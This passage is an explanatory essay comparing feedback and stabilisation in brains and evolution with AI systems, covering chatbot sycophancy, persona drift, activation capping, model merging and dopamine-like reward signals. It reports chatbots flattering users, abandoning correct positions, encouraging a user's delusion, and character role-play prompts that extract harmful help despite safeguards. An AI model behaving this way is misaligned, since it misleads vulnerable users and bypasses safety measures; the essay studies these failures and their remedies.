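| | Folie à deux | Coevolution | A person and a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Both people's beliefs | Inherited traits in both species | The person's beliefs and the text; the weights only after retraining |
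| How fast | Usually over a long, close relationship | Over generations | The text in seconds, the person in minutes to weeks, the weights in months |
| Can one side correct the other? | Yes, if one of them begins to doubt | Neither side has a truth to correct | Yes, in both directions, but the chatbot may not hold its position |

Dohnány and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to abandon their position too readily when someone challenges them. A user who rejects a sensible correction may therefore get an apology and renewed agreement, so chatbots may fail to correct the people who most need it.

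Chatbots can nonetheless correct people. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The AI's replies countered what people had said, so the feedback was negative instead of positive.

An experiment could directly test how much the chatbot's leaning toward the user's opinion matters. Researchers would recruit people with mild, harmless misconceptions, such as that muscle turns into fat, and have them talk to a chatbot over several days. For half of them, software would remove any sign of the person's opinion from each message before the chatbot received it. This would break the loop for real users, as the randomly erring bot did in the simulations. If people became surer of their misconceptions only when the chatbot could see their opinions, the feedback would be the cause. If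 both groups became equally sure, the cause would be something else, such as errors the chatbot makes regardless of who is asking.

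## What stops feedback in living systems from running away, and do AI systems have anything like it?

Learning in the brain relies on positive feedback, yet most brains keep their activity within a workable range for decades. Several kinds of negative feedback, working at very different speeds, help hold it there. The best-known kind is slow, and neuroscientists disagree about what makes up for that.

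### Why learning in the brain can run away

Neurons in the brain send electrical pulses to one another through connections called synapses. In Hebbian plasticity, a synapse gets stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. For example, if the smell of coffee often comes with its taste, neurons that respond to the smell become better at activating neurons that respond to the taste. But a stronger synapse also makes the two neurons active together more often, which strengthens the synapse further.

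A single synapse is enough to show the problem. Suppose the sending cell fires at a rate *x*, the synapse has strength *w*, and the receiving cell fires at the rate *y* = *wx*. If each step of learning strengthens the synapse in proportion to the activity of both cells, then

Δ*w* = *ηxy* = *ηx²w*,

where *η* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The growth is proportional to *w* itself, so each step multiplies the strength by 1 + *ηx²*. That is a gain above 1, however slow the learning. If *ηx²* is 0.01, the synapse doubles in strength about every 70 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times as strong as at the start.

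Real synapses can also weaken, and they have a maximum strength, but neither prevents runaway feedback. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* (Chistiakova, Bannon and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated neuron with 100 inputs. Within 100 seconds, every synapse had reached its maximum strength, and the neuron's firing rate had risen from 1.8 to 6.3 pulses a second. Because all its synapses were equally strong, the neuron could no longer respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. Under a learning rule that favoured weakening, about 40% of the synapses fell to zero, and the neuron almost stopped firing even though its inputs had become three times as active.

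A process called synaptic scaling has the opposite effect. When a neuron's activity stays too high for a long time, the cell weakens all its incoming synapses by the same factor, and when activity stays too low, it strengthens them. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, describe a classic experiment in which a chemical change altered the firing rate of neurons in a dish. Over the next 24 hours, the neurons returned to their usual rate, for example five pulses a second.

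If the factor is 0.78, two synapses with strengths of 1 and 3 end up at 0.78 and 2.34. The second is still three times as strong as the first, so the cell fires less but its inputs keep the relative strengths set by learning.

### The timing problem

Hebbian plasticity can start within seconds. Yger and Gilson (2015) estimate in *Models of Metaplasticity* that the resulting change settles over roughly ten minutes, while synaptic scaling takes about a day in a dish and two to three days in a living animal.

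Zenke and Gerstner therefore argue that scaling can't be what prevents runaway activity. They cite simulations of a brain-like network whose learning rule matched measurements from real synapses. The network stayed stable only if the correction responded within seconds to minutes. They think this estimate could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but probably not 100. Even if the true limit were ten minutes, a process that takes a day would be more than 100 times too slow.

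Making a slow correction stronger doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system is 10 units away from its target, and each step subtracts *k* times the current deviation. The next deviation is then (1 − *k*) times the current one, so the deviation shrinks toward zero for any *k* between 0 and 2. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the correction overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last.

Now suppose the correction uses the deviation from one step earlier. The deviations then follow

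*dₙ₊₁* = *dₙ* − *k* × *dₙ₋₁*,

and they die out only if *k* is below 1. Above 1/4, they oscillate.

| Correction | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current deviation, *k* = 1.2 | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One step late, *k* = 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| One step late, *k* = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
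| One step late, *k* = 1.2 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

A late correction therefore has to be gentle. But Hebbian plasticity also makes the deviation grow, and a gentle correction may be too weak to stop it. If the deviation would otherwise grow by a factor of *g* each step, *k* has to be above *g* − 1 to stop the growth and below 1 to avoid ever-larger swings. Any *k* between 0.5 and 1 works when *g* = 1.5, but no value works when *g* = 2. So if a deviation doubles before the correction can respond, the system is unstable however strong the correction is.

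### Faster compensation or restricted learning

Zenke and Gerstner conclude that the brain must have faster stabilisers as well. Their main candidate is heterosynaptic plasticity, in which strong activity in a neuron changes synapses that weren't active, often by weakening them. Chistiakova and colleagues also favour heterosynaptic plasticity, because the bursts of activity that trigger Hebbian plasticity trigger it too, and both work at about the same speed.

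A fast stabiliser with a single target can suppress useful signals, because neurons carry information by changing how much they fire. In an example from Zenke and Gerstner, a correction that takes two seconds would let through a signal lasting half a second but suppress one lasting more than five. It could also erase memories by weakening the synapses that store them. Zenke and Gerstner therefore propose an allowed range, with one process that acts only above an upper limit and another that acts only below a lower one, so that activity can vary freely in between. Slow scaling would still be useful for fine-tuning, for instance by gradually increasing the excitability of a neuron that never fires.

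How fast a stabiliser must act also depends on how much learning is going on. Wilmes and Clopath (2023), in *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, point out that many models assume synapses are always changing, whereas the brain can restrict plasticity to particular times and places. They simulated a network of 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons. When they slowed learning, made the neurons less excitable or increased inhibition, a slower correction was enough to keep the network stable, but its synapses changed less.

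Dendrites, the branches where neurons receive most of their input, eased this trade-off. Doubling the learning rate only in the dendrites harmed stability less than doubling it near the cell body, because the dendrites are partly separate from the part of the cell that fires. Restricting faster learning to a quarter of the neurons also helped.

This reply only partly closes the gap. In one of Wilmes and Clopath's examples, the network was stable with a correction time of 10 seconds but not 30, and they agree that the brain probably needs fast compensation too. Experiments haven't settled which process provides it. *Presynaptic inhibition rapidly stabilises recurrent excitation in the face of plasticity* proposes one that reduces the signals neurons send to one another. *Time-course and mechanisms of homeostatic plasticity* adds that some of the slow measurements are of synapses strengthening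 after a loss of input, whereas preventing runaway growth requires weakening synapses, which may work differently.

### What corrects an AI system?

To compare these processes with the stabilisers of an AI system, we can ask what each one measures, what its target is, how fast it acts, and who supplies it. Speed matters only relative to the speed of the loop. A correction that takes a week is fast enough for a loop that runs through yearly training runs, but too slow for a conversation that goes wrong in ten minutes.

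The KL penalty in preference training is fairly similar to a biological regulator. The penalty's target is the reference model, so the target changes whenever developers replace that model.

Fresh real data can correct a chain of models even if nothing measures their deviation from the real data. Suppose each model reproduces its training data faithfully, and 10% of every training set is real. Each round then removes 10% of any deviation, as a correction with *k* = 0.1 would. If the models exaggerate deviations in their training data, 10% real data can offset a gain of up to about 1.11 per round, because 1.11 × 0.9 is about 1. At higher gains, the deviation grows despite the real data.

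A verifier works more like a filter than a thermostat, because it responds to a change in the model's behaviour only if that change affects what it checks.

Release tests and rollback (returning to an earlier version) form a slower loop that includes people. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) sets out rules for this in systems such as robots. Under these rules, new software goes into use only if it is compatible and its behaviour in a trial stays within a set threshold. Riskier changes need human approval when the robot works around people. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but people had already been talking to it.

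### Correcting a conversation as it happens

Behaviour drift, a gradual change in how a model acts, can build up within a single conversation, too quickly for retraining to correct it. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Shortening the conversation history, which software does to save space, didn't reliably undo the drift. A single "anchor" to re-establish the assistant's role largely restored its usual tone, but was no better than a placebo at getting models to follow certain formatting rules again.

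*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a system that works almost exactly like a thermostat. One model plays a student with ADHD who is talking to a friend about school. A monitor receives ratings of how strongly the student shows each trait, compares them with the target ratings, and writes an instruction to correct any difference. It can strengthen or weaken a trait, but it acts only between messages.

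A much faster method works directly on a model's activations, the numbers the network calculates as it processes each token. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers. The researchers used an AI judge to discard answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations for each character. They also averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers.

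The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it answers ordinarily and its average activations when it fully plays a character. A model's position along the axis shows roughly how much it is behaving like its usual self. Roles such as consultant and evaluator are near the assistant end, while ghost and bard are near the other.

Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end of the axis changed its behaviour, so position on the axis helps determine how the model behaves. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

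Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI's own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply.

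Lu and colleagues take this to mean that a model's earlier position matters less than what the user has just written. If so, the feedback in these conversations runs largely through the user, who responds to the model's last reply. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a message also reveals the conversation's topic, such as code or grief, and the topic alone would help predict the model's position.

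Distance from the assistant end also predicted harmful answers, but only moderately. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a character in one turn and asked it a harmful question in the next. The further Qwen had moved from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer. But the demon was more harmful than the angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant end.

### A floor under the assistant

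To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the model's position along the axis. At several layers of the network, their method, called activation capping, replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h·v* − *τ*, 0).

Here *v* is the direction of the axis, *h·v* is the model's current position along it, and *τ* is the floor. If the floor is 10, the formula leaves a position of 12 unchanged and raises a position of 7 by 3. The correction removes the whole shortfall at once, like *k* = 1 with no delay. It acts at every token, so it is faster than retraining.

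The floor is more like the lower limit of Zenke and Gerstner's allowed range than a single set point. Constantly steering a model towards the assistant end also reduces harmful answers, but Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, says this can damage the model's abilities. Capping is meant to act only when the model leaves its normal range, but the floor that worked best was close to the average position of ordinary assistant answers, so it probably adjusts many of those slightly too.

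Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 88% of the time. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, according to the paper, or by roughly half, according to Anthropic's summary. Even a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of the prompts succeeding. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall, and a few rose slightly. The researchers also used these tests and prompts to choose the best settings, so the results may look a little better than they would on new tests.

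Capping also changed how models responded in longer conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, Qwen responded more cautiously. But Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with and without capping, so the user couldn't react to the more cautious replies. The test therefore shows that capping weakened the chatbot's part in the feedback loop, but it doesn't show how capping would affect a real person's beliefs.

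Requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved models away from the assistant end, so a floor might make fiction blander, and none of the four ability tests would detect that. The method requires access to a model's internals, and Lu and colleagues didn't test it on leading models or on models trained to reason at length.

Related methods that push activations constantly have clearer drawbacks. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that changing one behaviour significantly affected another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. Answers often became longer and more detailed, or shorter. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats steering as a trade-off between changing a model's behaviour and preserving its abilities. Capping should do less damage because it acts less often, if the floor is in the right place.

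A floor based on English is in the wrong place for other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the usual position of the same Qwen model in 31 languages and found it above the English floor only in English. In the other 30, capping would correct the model even in its normal state, and the corrections would generally be largest in languages with little text online.

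The direction of the axis also varied between languages. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the Spanish axis scored 0.91 against the English axis, and the Swahili axis scored 0.38. Two separate measurements of the English axis scored 0.97 against each other.

The misplaced floor wouldn't necessarily make answers in those languages worse. Yoo and colleagues didn't test capping, but in nine languages a constant push towards the assistant end cut the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. Still, capping was supposed to leave ordinary behaviour alone, and it would instead change that behaviour in every language except the one its designers used.

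### Who chooses the target?

The stabilisers in brains and AI systems differ most in where their targets come from.

| Stabiliser | What it measures | Target | How fast it acts | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic scaling | A neuron's average activity | A usual firing rate | Hours to days | The neuron |
| Heterosynaptic plasticity | Bursts of strong activity | Probably an upper limit | Seconds to minutes | The neuron |
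| KL penalty | Distance from a reference model | The reference model | Every training step | Developers |
| Fresh real data | Nothing | The real data | Every training round | Developers and the people who produce the data |
| Verifier | Whether an output passes a check | Passing | During training or filtering | Developers, using tests, measurements or rules of logic |
| Release tests and rollback | Test results and users' complaints | Acceptable behaviour | Days or longer | Developers |
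| Activation capping | Position along the Assistant Axis | A minimum position | Every token | Researchers, so far |

Natural selection shaped the brain's regulators, because animals whose brain activity ran out of control tended to leave fewer offspring. Living cells also maintain these regulators. A language model doesn't maintain its own stabilisers this way, so if developers retrain it, someone has to check whether the old axis and floor still fit. A company can also drop a safeguard that costs too much.

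Evolution doesn't guarantee stability, though. In sleep apnoea, the control of breathing can cause harmful swings. *Hyperexcitability and Homeostasis in Fragile X Syndrome* discusses an inherited condition in which brain circuits are too easily excited. A target that evolved in one environment can also do harm in another. For example, an appetite that helped people survive food shortages can make them ill when food is always available.

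Developers can choose a bad target from the start, and an effective stabiliser will then keep the system at that target. A reward based on users' immediate approval can make a chatbot reliably flattering, and a strong KL penalty can preserve the faults of the reference model. But developers can replace a bad target as soon as they recognise it. Yoo and colleagues suggest setting a separate floor for each language, which would take new measurements but no retraining.

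## What can a comparison between biology and AI prove?

In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" he had studied in his laboratory. Both give light and melt metals, for example. Pointed objects attracted the fluid, but Franklin didn't know whether they also attracted lightning. He thought they probably did, since the two agreed in every way he could compare, and he called for an experiment to find out.

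An argument by analogy starts from features that two things share and concludes that a further feature of one also belongs to the other (Paul Bartha, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). It can make a conclusion plausible enough to be worth testing, but it can't replace the test. This is also true of comparing a chain of language models to an island population, or a chatbot to an animal that seeks rewards.

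### Shared equations and shared causes

When we compare two things, we know that they share some features and differ in others, and we don't yet know about the rest. An island population and a chain of models are alike in that each generation is a limited sample of the one before. They differ in that developers can keep copies of old models. An argument by analogy is a guess about one of the unknown features, such as how much fresh real data a chain of models needs.

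Counting shared features doesn't show how strong an argument from analogy is, because some differences make it stronger. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life less likely.

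The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished formal analogies, in which two systems obey the same equation, from material analogies, which rest on observable similarities. The voltage along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along an idealised pipe equals the flow of water times a constant. An engineer can therefore use one system to calculate the behaviour of the other. But the shared equation applies only while the pipe and the wire are intact, since water pours out of a cut pipe while the current in a cut wire stops.

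Hesse thought a good scientific analogy needs material similarities, a causal link between the shared features and the predicted one, and no known difference in anything essential. Physicists learned a great deal about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, but by Hesse's standard the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat isn't conserved.

Bartha considers these requirements too strict. Physicists have made good use of purely formal analogies, and Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve features and the attraction to points. Bartha proposes two conditions instead. The shared features must be clearly connected to the predicted one in the familiar case. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

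### Four tests for a feedback analogy

In a feedback loop, the connection Bartha asks for is the rule that turns the state of one round into the state of the next. Before applying a biological rule to an AI system, we need to know what its quantities correspond to and whether they change in the same way. Even then, the outcome depends on the numbers in the rule, and the rule holds only while the loop stays closed. This suggests four tests:

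1. Do the variables correspond? Each quantity in the biological rule needs a counterpart that someone can measure in the AI system.
2. Does the same update rule hold? The counterparts must change from round to round in the same way.
3. Do the sign and gain agree? Both loops must enlarge deviations or both must reduce them, and at comparable rates.
4. Do the same things close the loop and end it? Otherwise, a remedy that works in one may do nothing in the other.

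Two systems can follow the same rule and still behave differently. In both a savings account and the early stage of an epidemic, each round multiplies the current amount by a fixed gain, which might be 1.03 a year for the savings and 2 every few days for the infections. If vaccination lowers the epidemic's gain to 0.9, the epidemic dies out under the same rule. An epidemic also slows down when it runs out of people to infect, whereas interest has no such limit.

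Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formula for analogical reasoning, so adding up the tests into a score would be a mistake. How much a failed test matters depends on the prediction.

### Counting real samples

The rule from population genetics that the number of real samples matters, not their share, is a useful prediction because researchers can check it.

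So far, the evidence for the comparison is mostly mathematical. Gilestro labels each of his biological comparisons according to whether he derived it, measured it in trained systems or left it as a hypothesis. He derived the formula for real samples, and his simulations matched it to within 0.5%. In trained networks, he confirmed that real data reduced collapse, but the details differed from those of the simple model. One network kept improving as the share of real data rose, while the simple model levelled off once that share reached a few per cent.

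Those experiments varied the share of real data, so they don't show whether the number of real samples or their share matters. To find out, researchers could give two chains of networks ten real samples per generation and add 200 synthetic samples in one chain but 2,000 in the other. According to Gilestro's full formula, the chains should keep 95.1% and 95.2% of the real data's diversity. If the share matters, the second chain should do much worse, because real samples make up only 0.5% of its data, compared with 4.8% in the first.

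Other research provides some support. Gilestro cites a study by Kazdan and colleagues in which the number of real samples predicted collapse better than their proportion did. He also notes that systems for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones replay anywhere from 1% to 25% old data, and that these figures agree once converted into examples per training step. But finding a pattern in old results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

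The four tests help show where the rule might fail. The variables correspond well, with training samples as gene copies and real samples as migrants. The update rule is exact only for a learner that copies frequencies, and trained networks add their own biases, which change the gain. Gilestro's formula also assumes that the source of fresh material never changes, which may not hold for AI. If developers collect "real" text from a web that is increasingly written by AI, the migrants come from a population that may have lost the same variants. In Gilestro's simulation, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovered what it had lost.

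### When should models stop merging?

In model merging, developers combine trained models by averaging their weights. Gilestro treats merging as the counterpart of sexual reproduction, which can bring together useful gene variants that arose in different parents. The comparison works in this respect, because when he merged three small models specialising in different kinds of problem, the merged model answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With larger models, the figures were 87% and 81%.

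But averaging doesn't follow the same update rule as genetic inheritance. A child receives a parent's gene variant whole or not at all, whereas averaging dilutes a skill that only one parent model has. On harder tasks, an averaged model and the best specialist both scored 41%, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%. Gilestro therefore compares averaging to blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents, which biologists abandoned in favour of Mendel's genetics.

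Genetic theory also suggests that mixing genes helps when partners carry different useful variants, and that natural selection should favour genes that reduce mixing when it brings no benefit. If the same applies to models, they should stop merging when their partners would add nothing new.

Gilestro tested this with three lineages descended from one small Qwen model. Each lineage learned the same six skills, one per generation, but in a different order. The skills included answering science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. At first, a lineage's partner therefore had only skills that the lineage lacked, but by the end both had the same six.

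Some lineages never merged, while others had to merge with another lineage in every generation. In a third group, merging was optional. Software scored the merged candidates and the unmerged model on test questions and kept the one with the highest score.

| Rule for merging | Average accuracy on all six skills after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 79.6% |
| Merge only if it improves the score | 79.2% |
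| Merge until the second generation, then stop | 79.3% |
| Always merge with another lineage | 27% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |

In the group that could decline, the share of refused merges rose from 44% to 100% as the partners' skills became more alike. This looked like the pattern genetic theory predicted. But the models were also getting older and learning more skills, so Gilestro repeated the experiment with partners that started with the same skills, differed most in the third generation and became alike again by the end.

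If the theory were right, refusals should have fallen and then risen. Instead they rose from 44% to 89%, much as before. Once Gilestro controlled for generation, the correlation between refusals and how much a partner had to offer was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Someone who had run only the first schedule would have reported that the genetic prediction was correct.

Two further schedules ruled out another explanation, that refusals rose because some skills required conflicting ways of answering, such as "yes" or "no" for one kind of question and "1" or "2" for another. Teaching the conflicting skills early or late made little difference to when refusals rose. Gilestro couldn't separate the two remaining explanations, the amount of training a model had received and the number of skills it had learned.

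Populations that evolve separately can accumulate genetic changes that are harmless on their own but damaging in combination, until they can no longer interbreed. A similar incompatibility also failed to appear when Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared original training. Each network scored only about 50% alone, but averaging the two produced one that scored 95.5%. Merging failed when he taught the two networks contradictory labels for the same images.

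### Dopamine and prediction errors

The comparison between dopamine and AI training starts from an equation that came partly from biology. Psychologists had proposed that animals learn when events differ from what they predicted. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into an algorithm called temporal difference learning. Its prediction error is

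δ = *r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *r* is the reward just received. *V*(*s*) is the future reward expected in the previous state, and *V*(*s′*) is the future reward expected in the new one. The discount factor, *γ*, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then receives juice with a reward value of 1. At first the light predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If each trial raises the light's value by half the error, the next errors are 0.5 and 0.25. This is negative feedback with a gain of 0.5. Once the light's value reaches 1, the juice produces no error, but leaving it out produces an error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An unexpected light now also produces an error, which is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 if *γ* = 0.9.

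In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, and less when an expected reward didn't arrive. A fully expected reward left their firing unchanged. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share of recorded neurons that responded this way at 55% to 80%.

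Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. A rat that already expects food after a tone normally learns nothing about a light added before the same food, because there is no prediction error. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in this kind of situation, the rats did learn about the new cue.

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) identified part of the mechanism in mice. When they used light to activate neurons that appear to represent expected value, dopamine neurons fired more as the activation began and less as it ended. During steady activation, dopamine fell slightly below its usual level. The equation predicts this too, because a constant value of 1 with no reward gives an error of *γ* − 1, which is negative whenever *γ* is below 1. They estimated *γ* at 0.53 per second,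 close to one earlier estimate of 0.56 but well below another of about 0.9.

The equation doesn't explain everything dopamine does. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The standard theory predicts that this should give the cues value of their own, but the rats learned only which events followed the cues. Dudhabhate and Costa expect neuroscientists either to improve the theory substantially or to abandon it.

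### Does a chatbot crave approval?

Some methods for training chatbots also compare rewards with predictions. They estimate how well an answer will score and make the answer more likely if it scores higher than predicted. The four tests show why this similarity doesn't imply that a chatbot gets something like a dopamine hit whenever a user praises it.

| | Learning with dopamine | Preference training | An ordinary chat |
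|---|---|---|---|
| What acts as the reward? | Food, water and other outcomes | A score based on people's preferences | Nothing; praise is more text to read |
| What does the prediction error change? | Connections between neurons | The model's weights | There is no training error, and the weights stay fixed |
| What stops the change? | The animal predicts the outcome correctly | Developers stop training, or the scores stop improving | The question doesn't arise |

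Telling an AI system "great answer" may make its next reply warmer, and may influence a future version if the company trains on the conversation, but the system receives no training reward during the chat.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) explains that training software uses reward to adjust a model's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Even during training, the model doesn't receive the reward as a dog receives a biscuit. Ringer compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Eventually their descendants sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. The comparison isn't exact, because training adjusts one network instead of replacing it with offspring, but it shows how reward can shape behaviour without becoming something the model wants.

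A model may also learn a different goal from the one its reward suggests. Ringer describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI system was rewarded for reaching a coin in a game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to the left, the system still went right. Similarly, rewarding flattery could produce a model that habitually agrees with people but has no general aim of winning their approval.

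Training could still produce a model that seeks high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training might favour a single goal that applies in every situation, because patterns of thought that are widely useful get reinforced more often. Researchers can't tell from the prediction error equation whether a particular model has such a goal, so they have to examine its behaviour.

Research on animals suggests a way to test whether a chatbot seeks approval. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that learned to press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, some of which kept pressing even when they also received foot shocks. Researchers could test whether a chatbot gives up accuracy, task success or other things it normally pursues in order to gain approval, and whether it does so in unfamiliar situations. If it does, that would be evidence that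 it seeks approval, though it wouldn't show that the chatbot feels a craving.

A recent finding makes the comparison with dopamine look closer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) identified what they call "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" inside language models. The value neurons help predict whether the model will answer correctly. The dopamine neurons tend to become more active when the model makes unexpected progress on a problem and less active when it makes a mistake.

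The value neurons seem to matter for reasoning. When Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of them in one layer of a Qwen model, its score on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, but its recall of facts barely changed. Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. They describe this evidence as preliminary, partly because the neurons they selected may simply have been unusually active.

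Even if the finding is correct, these neurons track expected correctness on reasoning tasks, not approval from users. The model may contain a quantity similar to the animal's prediction error, but during a chat it has no update rule to turn that error into lasting learning.

### Models are not organisms

Differences in inheritance affect almost every comparison between AI and evolution. Animals generally don't genetically pass on what they learn. In Gilestro's merging experiments, by contrast, every new model started with the weights its parent had acquired through training. A useful skill or harmful habit can therefore pass directly to the next generation, without a mutation having to arise and spread, so biological predictions about the speed of evolution may not apply to AI.

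Developers can also copy a model exactly and restore an old version from a backup. Unlike a closed population that has lost a gene variant, a company can recover a lost ability if it has kept an earlier model and notices what is missing. Dormant seeds are a partial counterpart in biology, since they can sprout years later and breed with newer plants. Gilestro's lineages did better when they merged with their own stored ancestors than with their contemporaries, but they did better still without merging.

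Developers also shape models with aims in mind, whereas natural selection has no goal. They choose which outputs to reward, what data to add and which models to combine. Population genetics can help predict the effects of those choices, but not which choices a company will make. Selective breeding is therefore a closer comparison than evolution in the wild, although developers, unlike breeders, can restore an earlier generation from a saved file.

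Gilestro nevertheless concludes that the theory transfers "almost wholesale" from biology to AI. His evidence supports this best for random sampling, where the same mathematics describes both gene copies and a simple learner. The evidence is weaker for merging, where some predictions failed and others have not been tested in language models. For example, his claim that merging can damage skills that depend on one another rests only on simulations.

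Riis is more cautious about his own theory. He uses simple *n*-gram models because he can solve them exactly, not because transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, follow the same equations. The theory is still relevant to chatbots because both kinds of model learn to predict the next token from public text, so a change in that text should shift both in the same direction. Riis found this when he trained a small neural network and an *n*-gram model on the same text, but how closely a model matches the text's statistics still depends on its design and training.
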